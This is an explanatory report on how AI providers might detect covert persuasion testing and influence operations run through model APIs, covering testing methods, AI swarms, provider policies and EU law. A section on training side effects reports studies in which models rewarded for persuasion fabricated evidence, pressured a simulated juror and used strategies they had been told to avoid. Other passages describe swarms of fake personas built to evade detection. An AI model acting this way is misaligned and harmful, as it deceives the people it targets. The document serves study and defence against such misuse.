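# Detecting live persuasion experiments run through a model API

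## What is a live persuasion experiment, and why would a model provider look for one?

A live persuasion experiment sends different messages to real people in ordinary surroundings and measures which one changes what they think or do. Retailers have long tested adverts this way, and political campaigns have long tested their appeals to voters. When a customer uses a language model to write the messages, the company selling access to the model can see part of the experiment. Detection means working out from that part whether the customer is testing messages on the public, and whether the tests serve a covert influence operation or ordinary marketing.

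A provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A business can build a model into its own software through a model API (application programming interface), which lets the software send requests to the provider's model and get text back. The customer is the person or organisation that holds the API account. End users are the people who use what the customer builds, and the provider may know very little about them.

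A charity raising money for flood relief, for example, might have 30,000 supporters on its mailing list. Its software prompts the model for three email appeals. One tells a single family's story, one gives the number of homes lost, and one promises that a rich donor will match every gift. These are variants, meaning versions of a message under test. The charity sends each variant to 10,000 supporters picked at random, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the wording and not from who happened to receive it. It then counts the gifts, which might be 300 for the family story, 240 for the matching offer and 150 for the lost homes. These counts are outcome data, a term that covers any measured response, including clicks, replies and changes of opinion in a survey.

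The charity could stop there and use the family story next time. Or it could give the model the three counts, ask for three new versions of the family story, test those, and repeat the process. It would then be running a closed loop, in which the measured responses determine which messages it writes or sends next.

The supporters in this example receive emails but never use the software, so they are not end users. If the charity subscribed to a fundraising tool instead of holding its own account, the tool's maker would be the customer, the charity's staff would be end users, and the provider would see one account serving perhaps hundreds of charities.

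### What it is easily confused with

A lot of API traffic looks like the charity's but isn't part of an experiment. Most persuasive writing is never tested. For example, a shopkeeper who asks for ten slogans and picks the one she likes has ten variants but no outcome data, so she isn't running an experiment, though her request may look exactly like the charity's first request.

Tests on simulated audiences are harder to distinguish from live experiments. A customer can ask the model to play 500 voters of different ages and incomes and report how each would react to a leaflet. Like a live experiment, this involves variants, scores and often a loop, but no member of the public has read anything. The customer might well be rehearsing for a live experiment, or might never send the leaflet.

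Other studies test persuasion on real people who have agreed to take part. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared frontier models with champion debaters and professional political canvassers. According to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the models moved people's views about five points more than the human experts did across nearly 20,000 text conversations, and got people to give more real money to charity. But these people had signed up for a study, which is different from receiving an unexpected email.

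### The detection problem

Nothing the charity did should trouble anyone. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) points out that governments, companies and parties use persuasive appeals to get people to eat better, buy a product or vote for a candidate. The study tested adverts matched to personality on more than 3.5 million people and, as Scientific American reports, counted the clicks and purchases that followed. Shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described campaigns experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. A provider that flagged every customer who tests messages would flag ordinary advertisers.

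Providers worry about a customer using the same method to deceive the people it targets. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar line. Its definition of manipulation includes any attempt to change people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent, and it acknowledges that much of AI's influence is benign.

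The provider may never see the part of the operation that determines which side of this line a customer is on. Suppose the three flood appeals go out from 300 social media accounts that pose as neighbours of the victims, all run from one office to turn a town against its mayor. Social media companies use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. The random split, the counts and the second round of writing could all stay the same, as could much of the text. The deception is mainly about who appears to be speaking, which the customer can decide after the model has produced the text.

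A provider therefore has to infer the purpose from usage signatures, which are patterns in requests, timing, files or account details that make one kind of use more likely than another. This inference can miss real operations and wrongly flag honest customers, and three measures describe how often that happens. Suppose ten customers run covert tests and 1,000 run legitimate ones, and a detector flags eight of the ten and 20 of the 1,000. Recall is the share of real misuse that the detector flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate use that it flags, here 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse, here eight out of 28, or 29%. Most of the flagged accounts are honest despite the low false-positive rate because honest customers far outnumber those running covert tests.

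### The argument from AI swarms

Influence operations are old, and many have achieved little. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, makes the case for taking covert message testing more seriously now. It describes swarms, which are groups of AI agents (programs in which a model plans and acts with some independence). It defines a malicious swarm as one that keeps persistent identities and memory, coordinates toward shared objectives while varying its tone and content, adapts in real time to how people respond, needs minimal human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

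Schroeder and colleagues begin with an operation that seems to have changed few minds. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a propaganda campaign on Twitter. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers later detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues do not call the operation a complete failure, since it also aimed to spread distrust, but they think it shows how campaigns staffed by people are limited by cost, speed and how rarely the staff can revise their approach. AI agents would loosen all of these limits. With enough data on engagement, a swarm "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" (an A/B test compares two variants), spread the winning variants at machine speed and start again. This is the same closed loop as the charity's, but run through thousands of fake personas. Schroeder described it more plainly in a University of British Columbia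 press release, *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026): "They probe audiences with many variants, measure responses and amplify the winners."

A swarm could also shift opinion without winning many arguments. If readers see the same opinion in apparently separate communities, from accounts that seem unrelated, they may conclude that most people hold it and move toward it themselves. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus. They expect it to be harder to detect than older operations, because detection on social media mostly looks for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, and agents can vary what they write and when they post.

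This forecast is based on argument, not on a swarm experiment, and the article describes its pathways of harm as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, advertising markets and moderation work. UBC says that full-scale swarms remain theoretical, and quotes Jonas Kunst, the article's last author, as saying "We're not predicting outcomes". Nine months later, in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) still saw "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect teams that mix people and models to come first.

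The Russian example also supports the forecast less well than it first appears to. If so few users saw most of the posts, the operation had trouble reaching people, and better wording would not obviously fix that. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content does, while a highly persuasive message is rarely even tens of times more persuasive than an average one. A swarm's operator could respond by testing for shares and follows, since a closed loop improves whatever its outcome data measure, but this would improve how far messages spread, not necessarily how well they persuade.

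### The strongest doubt

The best measured evidence against the forecast comes from a field experiment that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. One group's chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups kept the unmodified chatbot for the full eight weeks, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

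Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions spread around their average). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would equal about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Yet among those who did hear the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, still far below that of the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those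 whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views shifted no more. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to go on using it.

This result counts heavily against one step in the argument about swarms, but not much against the rest. Schroeder and colleagues rely on laboratory findings that models can shift deep-seated beliefs, and the experiment shows that much of that power can vanish once people use a chatbot for their own purposes. But it tested one assistant under a deliberately restrained instruction, on people who knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. It did not test a system that repeatedly rewrites its messages based on what worked, and a lone assistant cannot imitate a crowd. Andrea Baronchelli, a co-author of the *Science* article, told City St George's, his university in London,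 that the article is about a shift in risk from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms. A small effect from private conversations does almost nothing to rule out that possibility, which no one has yet measured for a swarm.

Evidence from outside the studies is inconclusive. Tadepalli argues that persuasion as strong as the studies report should be visible in politics by now, and finds no evidence of it. That is a fair challenge, but the lack of evidence means less here than it would elsewhere, because people running a covert operation try not to leave any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls real-world evidence limited. It suggests that the cost of distribution and the difficulty of persuasion may keep the effects small, and that training on user feedback could make future models more persuasive.

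A provider has reason to look even if the sceptics are right about the size of the effect. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that fears about AI persuasion will outstrip reality, yet it expects some of the largest political effects where AI makes production and monitoring easier for actors with few resources. A small group that could never have paid a team of writers can now pay for model output by the request. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues list translation, message variation and support for persistent personas among models' contributions to mixed teams, and a provider sells all of these to honest customers every day. An operation that impersonates a town's residents deceives them whether or not it changes any votes, and Velez and colleagues note that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Providers won't be able to see some of these operations,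 because small models that anyone can download and run on ordinary hardware already write short political posts as invented people.

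## How does the testing loop work, and how much of it can the provider see?

The charity with the flood appeals repeats five steps. It writes the variants, assigns supporters to them, sends the emails, counts the gifts, and picks a winner or asks for new versions. The model helps with the first step and perhaps the last. The others happen in the charity's mailing software and its supporters' inboxes, which the provider normally can't see.

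The operator and the platform see other parts of the loop. The operator runs the experiment and may be the customer or the customer's client. The platform is the service that carries the message, such as a social network, advertising system or email service.

| Step | Operator sees | Provider sees | Platform sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write variants | Everything, including later edits | The prompts and the text its model returns | Nothing |
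| Assign people | Everything | Usually nothing | The split, if it does the splitting; otherwise only who receives what |
| Send | Everything | Usually nothing, unless an AI agent does the posting | The sending accounts, the timing and the final wording |
| Collect outcome data | Whatever it can measure | Only figures that the customer shares | Views, clicks and replies on its own service |
| Choose or rewrite | Everything | Requests for rewrites, with any results they include | Which messages continue and which stop |

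Even at the writing step, a provider may see only some of the drafts. Operators edit them and add their own, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work.

A provider can see more of the later steps when the customer hands more of the work to the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fake-news operation in Bangladesh whose software called the company's API for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. A second program queued the finished videos on YouTube. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but could not trace all of the output to specific channels. In a Malaysian case, a customer used Claude, Anthropic's model, to build dashboards that tracked likes and views from about a thousand fake accounts. Anthropic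 could see this outcome data, including some figures in the millions, but could not verify it because it came from the customer's own tools.

Occasionally one company sees nearly the whole testing loop. Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text. Each advertiser can select up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system shows them to users, favours those that perform best and counts the clicks. A provider that only sells access to a model sees the text being generated, while a social network that only carries the posts sees which versions are shown and how users respond.

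### Fixed tests and bandits

The simplest testing loop is a fixed A/B test. The operator decides in advance how many people will get each variant, waits for the results, and sends the winner to everyone else. The drawback is that many people receive the weaker message until the test ends.

A bandit algorithm shifts traffic toward the best-performing variant while the test is still running. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines has to balance playing the one that has paid best so far against trying the others in case they pay more. Thompson sampling, a common way to strike this balance, gives each variant a share of the next messages equal to the probability, given the results so far, that it is the best.

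Suppose variants A and B each go to 1,000 people, and A gets 20 clicks while B gets 30. Luck could explain some of the gap, so Thompson sampling treats each click rate as a range of plausible values. If the operator starts with no opinion about the rates, the values for A follow a Beta(21, 981) distribution, whose parameters are the clicks plus one and the non-clicks plus one. The values for B follow Beta(31, 971). A's distribution centres on about 2.1% and B's on about 3.1%, each with a standard deviation of roughly half a percentage point, so they overlap. For each new message, the operator's software draws one value at random from each distribution and sends the variant with the higher value, which is B about 92% of the time.

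If the next batch has 10,000 messages and the true click rates are 2% for A and 3% for B, the bandit's expected total is 292 clicks, compared with 250 from an even split. B's share of the following batch would then rise to about 99%. If B had just been lucky in the first round, the responses of the 800 people who still receive A would give A a chance to catch up.

A fixed test requires stronger evidence, and by the usual 5% standard the operator could not yet call B the winner from the same numbers. If the two variants were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time.

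*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandit that Meta ran on a promotional email with 5.1 million recipients and 50 variants, 10 from people and 40 from a model. Meta split the first batch of recipients evenly among the variants, then used Thompson sampling to allocate two more batches. In a simulation based on the results, the bandit was no better than an even split at finding a message that beat the best human one, but it lost about 65% fewer opens to weak messages.

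Ordinary testing software can do the arithmetic for either kind of test without the model, so a provider would learn nothing from the test itself. It might see a request that appears to contain test results, but this can be misleading. Meta's system gave the writing model a list of its own email drafts, ranked from best to worst, and asked what made the top ones better. A small model trained on past experiments had predicted the ranking before anyone received the drafts. The prompt labelled the ranking as a prediction, but the request still looks like a customer feeding back live results. Meta later used live results to choose which email to send, without another request to the writing model, so those results did not appear in a prompt.

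### Training on the results

The operator can also use outcome data to train a model, which can then apply the results of past tests to untested messages. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its advertising tool. Facebook advertisers often run several texts with the same image, title and audience. The team collected pairs of such texts, noted which had the higher click rate, and used the pairs to train a reward model, which scores a new text by how well it is likely to perform. They then used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on a version of Meta's Llama 2 model. The model wrote ads repeatedly, and the team adjusted it to make high-scoring ads more likely. They also had to penalise length because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

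An operator can skip the second stage and use the reward model as a filter. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn of a new conversation, a model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

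How much of this a provider can see depends on where the training happens. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model, a version of GPT-4o, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. OpenAI therefore received the conversations and outcomes the model learned from, which is much more than it would see from a customer who kept the results in a spreadsheet. But Meta's ad model started from Llama 2, which anyone can download and train on their own machines. An operator who does this sends no outcome data or text requests to a provider.

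### How many people, and how many API calls?

Small differences between messages take a great many people to detect. Suppose an operator wants to tell a click rate of 2.0% from one of 2.2%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real (the power). The standard formula for the number of recipients per variant is

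n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. With 0.020 and 0.022, the answer is about 80,000 recipients per variant, or 160,000 for the pair. Telling 2% from 3% would take only about 3,800 per variant. The required number grows with the square of the precision, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the audience.

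Changes of opinion are even harder to test. By the same standards, detecting a shift as small as the one in Velez and colleagues' experiment (0.034 standard deviations) would take about 13,600 people in each group, all willing to answer a survey. This gives operators a reason to optimise for clicks instead.

None of these recipients adds to the provider's traffic. A single API call can produce both variants for an audience of 160,000. In Meta's email experiment, each run of the writing process took three calls: one for five drafts, one for a critique, and one for five more drafts. Human reviewers then looked at the top draft of each run. If each of the 40 AI-written variants came from its own run, the writing took at least 120 calls, or about one for every 42,500 recipients. A shop could make as many calls to get descriptions of 120 products.

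Experiments that persuade through conversation are very different because each reply depends on what the person has just written, so the software has to call the model at every turn. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study lasted seven turns on average. At that length, 10,000 conversations require about 70,000 replies, or 840,000 pieces of text if the software chooses each reply from 12 candidates. A conversational test on 10,000 people could therefore generate hundreds of times more traffic than an email test on five million, so the provider can infer very little from an account's API volume about how many people the account reaches.

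The provider also sees much more of the content when the test uses conversations instead of emails. In an email test it sees the drafts, while in a conversation it processes the replies of the person being persuaded, which may show whether the argument is working. Operators who use a provider's API face a trade-off, because conversation exposes far more of the experiment but also persuades better. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

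### What testing gains on live audiences

The best evidence that the loop works comes from advertising, where the outcome data are real clicks. Jiang and colleagues trained a model, AdLlama, on past clicks and tested it in a ten-week trial from February to April 2024. They randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or to a model trained only to imitate a curated set of ads. The advertisers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. They also created 18.5% more variations, which suggests that they liked what it wrote.

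The trial was large and measured real behaviour, but its standard error is compatible with a gain of anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. It compared two models, so it can't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than a person. Jiang and colleagues describe the training as a single offline round, in which AdLlama learned from old clicks. Clicks on its own ads did not feed back into it during the trial.

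In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a team at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, came closer to a continuous loop. They had a model write a million titles for 200,000 products and showed them to shoppers for two weeks alongside the human-written titles. They then trained the model on the titles that had beaten the human ones. In a further two-week test on new products, the trained model's titles had a click rate 4.8% higher than the human titles. Titles from a model given only a simple prompt did 9.8% worse than the human ones. After Alibaba deployed the system on all its traffic, the gain was 1.1%, which is probably the better guide to how well the method works at scale.

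Clicks in Alibaba's data were also noisy. Most products received few views, and at a click rate of 2%, 100 views produce only about two clicks. A model trained on products with 100 views or fewer picked the better of two titles only 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Training on products with more than 500 views raised this only to 57.6%. Chen and colleagues dealt with the noise by running the test twice in parallel and giving less weight to results that did not appear in both. For a small operator with a few hundred followers, differences in clicks would mostly be due to chance.

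Lee and colleagues report much larger gains for Meta's email. The best AI-written variant had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, and the model wrote all six of the top variants. Two other experiments, on a push notification and a second email, found gains of 46.7% and 36.2%. These figures partly reflect the larger number of AI attempts, since the best of 40 messages will tend to beat the best of ten even if the writers are equally good. Only 22 of the 50 variants did better than the average human message, and the variant that the predictive model rated highest finished 43rd. The system worked because it could try many messages on millions of people and keep the rare good ones, and an operator without that audience would not get the same benefit. Open rates also don't measure what readers did next, and Lee and colleagues do not report purchases.

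### What training gains on opinions

Studies of political persuasion mostly measure opinions in surveys, because platforms don't record whether people change their minds. In these studies, a model without special training has no clear advantage over human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between models and humans. Its search ended in May 2025, so it doesn't include the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, in which frontier models were more persuasive than expert humans.

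Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes a model more persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about political issues from a list of 707, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Post-training, which is any training after a model has learned general language patterns, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

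Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.3 points for models that anyone can download, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator with little money could therefore match what was recently a leading commercial model without going through a provider.

Researchers don't yet agree on which kind of training works. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable gain from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy successful examples. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found the reverse. In their survey experiment with 835 people, training a model to copy persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training on pairs of stronger and weaker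 arguments added almost nothing (0.03). However, the starting model had been trained on conspiracy websites, so it was easy to improve on, and with about 167 people per condition the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain from the second stage. Participants also read fixed texts instead of holding conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues' study is larger and deserves more weight, but neither study gives an operator much evidence about what would work on people who have not signed up to read political arguments.

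The artificial setting limits all the survey results. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, who spent nine minutes on average discussing politics with a chatbot. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so the changes were not just politeness. But Velez and colleagues found a much weaker effect in ordinary chatbot use. The advertising trials took place in ordinary surroundings but measured only clicks and opens. None of these studies tested a closed loop on live audiences with political opinion as the outcome, which is the case that matters most for covert influence.

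### Side effects of training for persuasion

A model that learns only from results may pick up methods that nobody asked for. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with records of 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. One model played the prosecutor and tried to persuade a second model, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to speak. Its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

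With a juror that started at 10%, the smaller of the two main models shifted the probability by 0.86 after training, up from 0.49 before. The models also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to inventing more than six after 100 training steps. The number of distinct undesirable strategies per trial, which include misrepresentation and pressuring the juror to change its mind, rose by more than 25%. This behavior carried over to simulated house sales and nutrition advice, which were not part of the training.

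Wei and colleagues attribute this to the reward. Invented evidence, misrepresentation and pressure were among the strategies most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. Logical argument was also associated with a change, but the reward for the same result was the same whether the method was honest or dishonest. Some of the lying may not have been deliberate, because the models also became worse at recognising that claims they had invented were false.

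The juror in this experiment was a language model, not a human, and it could check claims only against the evidence in front of it. The same model also judged which strategies the prosecutor had used. People may respond differently. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information on human participants, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. Yet they too found that accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Their reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in the downloadable models by about two percentage points. Telling a 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share from 78% to 62%. Their results suggest that a model pushed to produce more facts also produces more false claims, and that people are persuaded by the quantity of apparent facts.

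In either case, a customer who asks only for better results can end up sending out falsehoods. This could happen to an honest advertiser as easily as to a covert operation, so false claims in a model's output are weak evidence of the customer's intent.

Wei and colleagues also tested remedies. Telling the model which strategies were off limits helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on, and the model sometimes listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and then used them. Subtracting points for each undesirable strategy worked better and cut their number by more than half, but the smaller model's persuasiveness then rose by only about 27%. Adding examples of honest persuasion before the training began worked best. Whoever trains the model decides whether to use these remedies, so the provider has no say when an operator trains a downloaded model.

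## Which persuasion experiments break providers' rules or the law?

Anyone who trains a downloaded model must obey the law and the model's licence. API customers must also follow the provider's usage policy, the part of the contract that lists forbidden uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid deception, but none forbids testing messages on the public. They differ most over honest political campaigning. OpenAI bans much of it, Anthropic allows it, and Google has no specific rule about it.

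### What the three policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect in their current form on 20 November 2026, eight days after the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) was last changed on 17 December 2024. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines what OpenAI means by campaigning. The table includes astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

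| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Bans "political campaigning" and "lobbying" | Allows it if it is not deceptive | Has no specific rule |
| Fake personas | Bans "deceit" and "impersonation" | Bans personas that mislead people about who is speaking | Bans impersonating a real individual in order to deceive |
| Deceptive amplification | Bans astroturfing | Bans misleading people about "how widely a view is held" | Has only a general ban on "deceptive actions" |
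| Targeting | Bans deciding which voter gets which campaign message, and profiling people by personal traits | Has no general ban, but privacy rules apply | Has no general ban, but privacy rules apply |
| Manipulation | Bans using its services to "manipulate or deceive people" | Bans "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" that impair decisions | Has no separate rule beyond deception |

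Anthropic's rules on fakery are the most detailed. They prohibit invented people, media outlets and organisations, hidden sponsorship, and networks of websites or accounts that conceal a common source. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), all this was already prohibited, but the rules were scattered across several sections. The company combined them into one section after finding state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The section applies to commerce as well as politics, so it prohibits a shop's fake reviews as well as fake voters. It also covers building or improving tools for deceptive campaigns. A customer who has Claude write a dashboard comparing how many likes a thousand fake accounts receive therefore breaks the rules, even if a person writes every post.

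Google's wording leaves more to interpretation. Its impersonation rule covers "an individual (living or dead)", so it doesn't obviously apply to a made-up neighbour of the flood victims. Inventing one probably does fall under the general ban on deceptive actions and the rule against passing off generated content as solely human work in order to deceive. Google may make exceptions for scientific or educational work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

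### OpenAI's ban on campaigning is narrower than it looks

OpenAI's help page narrows the usage policy's ban on campaign use to "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The policy alone would stop a campaign worker from using ChatGPT for almost anything. Under the narrower rule, campaign staff may use OpenAI's models to summarise polls, write internal memos, draft a speech or think up slogans that a person will deliver, but not to produce campaign emails, texts, social media posts or personalised ads. OpenAI prohibits messages for particular segments of voters "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". These limits apply to every user, including supporters with no connection to the campaign.

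OpenAI's public explanation is closer to the help page than to the policy. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) says campaigns can use OpenAI's tools for "responsible, human-directed work", including everyday writing and translation. In June, Bernard (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that this contrasts with the formal ban. OpenAI repeated the explanation in October, but the policy that took effect a month later still bans political campaigning without qualification.

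The help page removes most of the contradiction, but it depends heavily on the word "scaled", and OpenAI doesn't say how many messages that means. A translated letter to one voter seems acceptable, while 10,000 automated emails clearly are not. A campaign could fall between these cases by asking for three versions of one email, as the flood charity did, and sending them to a long mailing list. Even this small request probably breaks the rule, because the help page lists campaign emails among its prohibited examples.

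OpenAI says these limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. This is a reason for caution about all mass political messaging, whether honest or dishonest.

### How Anthropic came to accept campaign content

Anthropic used to be stricter than OpenAI is now. In February 2024, it told customers in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) that they could not use its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. The June version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) barred them from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", which, read literally, covered a leaflet supporting a new cycle lane.

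Anthropic dropped the blanket ban in 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) reported complaints that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, the rules instead prohibited political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved voter and campaign targeting. By April 2026, Anthropic was testing its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives "creating campaign content" as an example of a legitimate request.

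The version of 12 November 2026 went further by dropping the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The new version also removed automatically published content from the list of high-risk uses, which require human review and disclosure that AI was involved. A campaign can now have Claude write a different appeal for each group of voters, but the campaign may not send mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin. Consumer-facing chatbots must still identify themselves as AI.

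Dropping the targeting rule may matter less for persuasion than it seems, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring an argument to the individual added less than half a point. Voters may still object to a campaign using their personal data this way, and privacy law covers some such uses.

OpenAI restricts campaigns by the scale and form of their messages, while Anthropic restricts them by whether they are honest about who is speaking. Anthropic's rule fits the harm better because it leaves ordinary candidates alone, but it is harder to enforce from API traffic. A reviewer can tell from the text that an email supports a candidate, but not whether an appeal signed "a worried mother of two" really comes from one.

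Customers can also choose among providers. Bernard notes that Perplexity, an AI search company, prohibits use for political campaigns, while xAI, the developer of Grok, has no clear policy on elections.

### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

Usage policies govern what customers do. Several AI companies also have safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards required for models that have them. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

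That decision is defensible because the harm from a persuasive model depends on who uses it and how many people they reach, and a test before release can't measure either. But it also meant that a jump in persuasive ability would no longer trigger extra safeguards under the framework. Much of the protection then depended on OpenAI noticing misuse after release.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, moved the other way in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. A customer's experiment can't cross this threshold, because the threshold applies to the model's abilities and not to anyone's conduct. A model far below it could still write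 adequate posts for 300 fake neighbours.

Before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, Anthropic tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

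### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain manipulative uses since 2 February 2025. Article 5 sets several conditions, and a use must meet all of them to be illegal:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
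- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Testing subject lines does not meet the first condition. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are also not harmful manipulation in themselves. Messages from fake citizens are deceptive, so they meet the first condition, but a prosecutor would still have to show significant harm. That would be straightforward if the messages led pensioners to hand over their savings, but much harder if they shifted a town's opinion of its mayor by a point. The Act does not specify how to measure that kind of harm.

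Honest operators also have some reason to be careful, because the ban covers distortion whether it is the aim or only the effect, and the preamble does not require an intention to cause significant harm. A company whose closed loop drifted into making things up, as Wei and colleagues' model prosecutor did, could not safely assume that its good intentions would protect it.

Disclosure duties under the Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act also classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, except where voters never see the output directly. The stricter duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due in August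 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

### Political advertising and research consent

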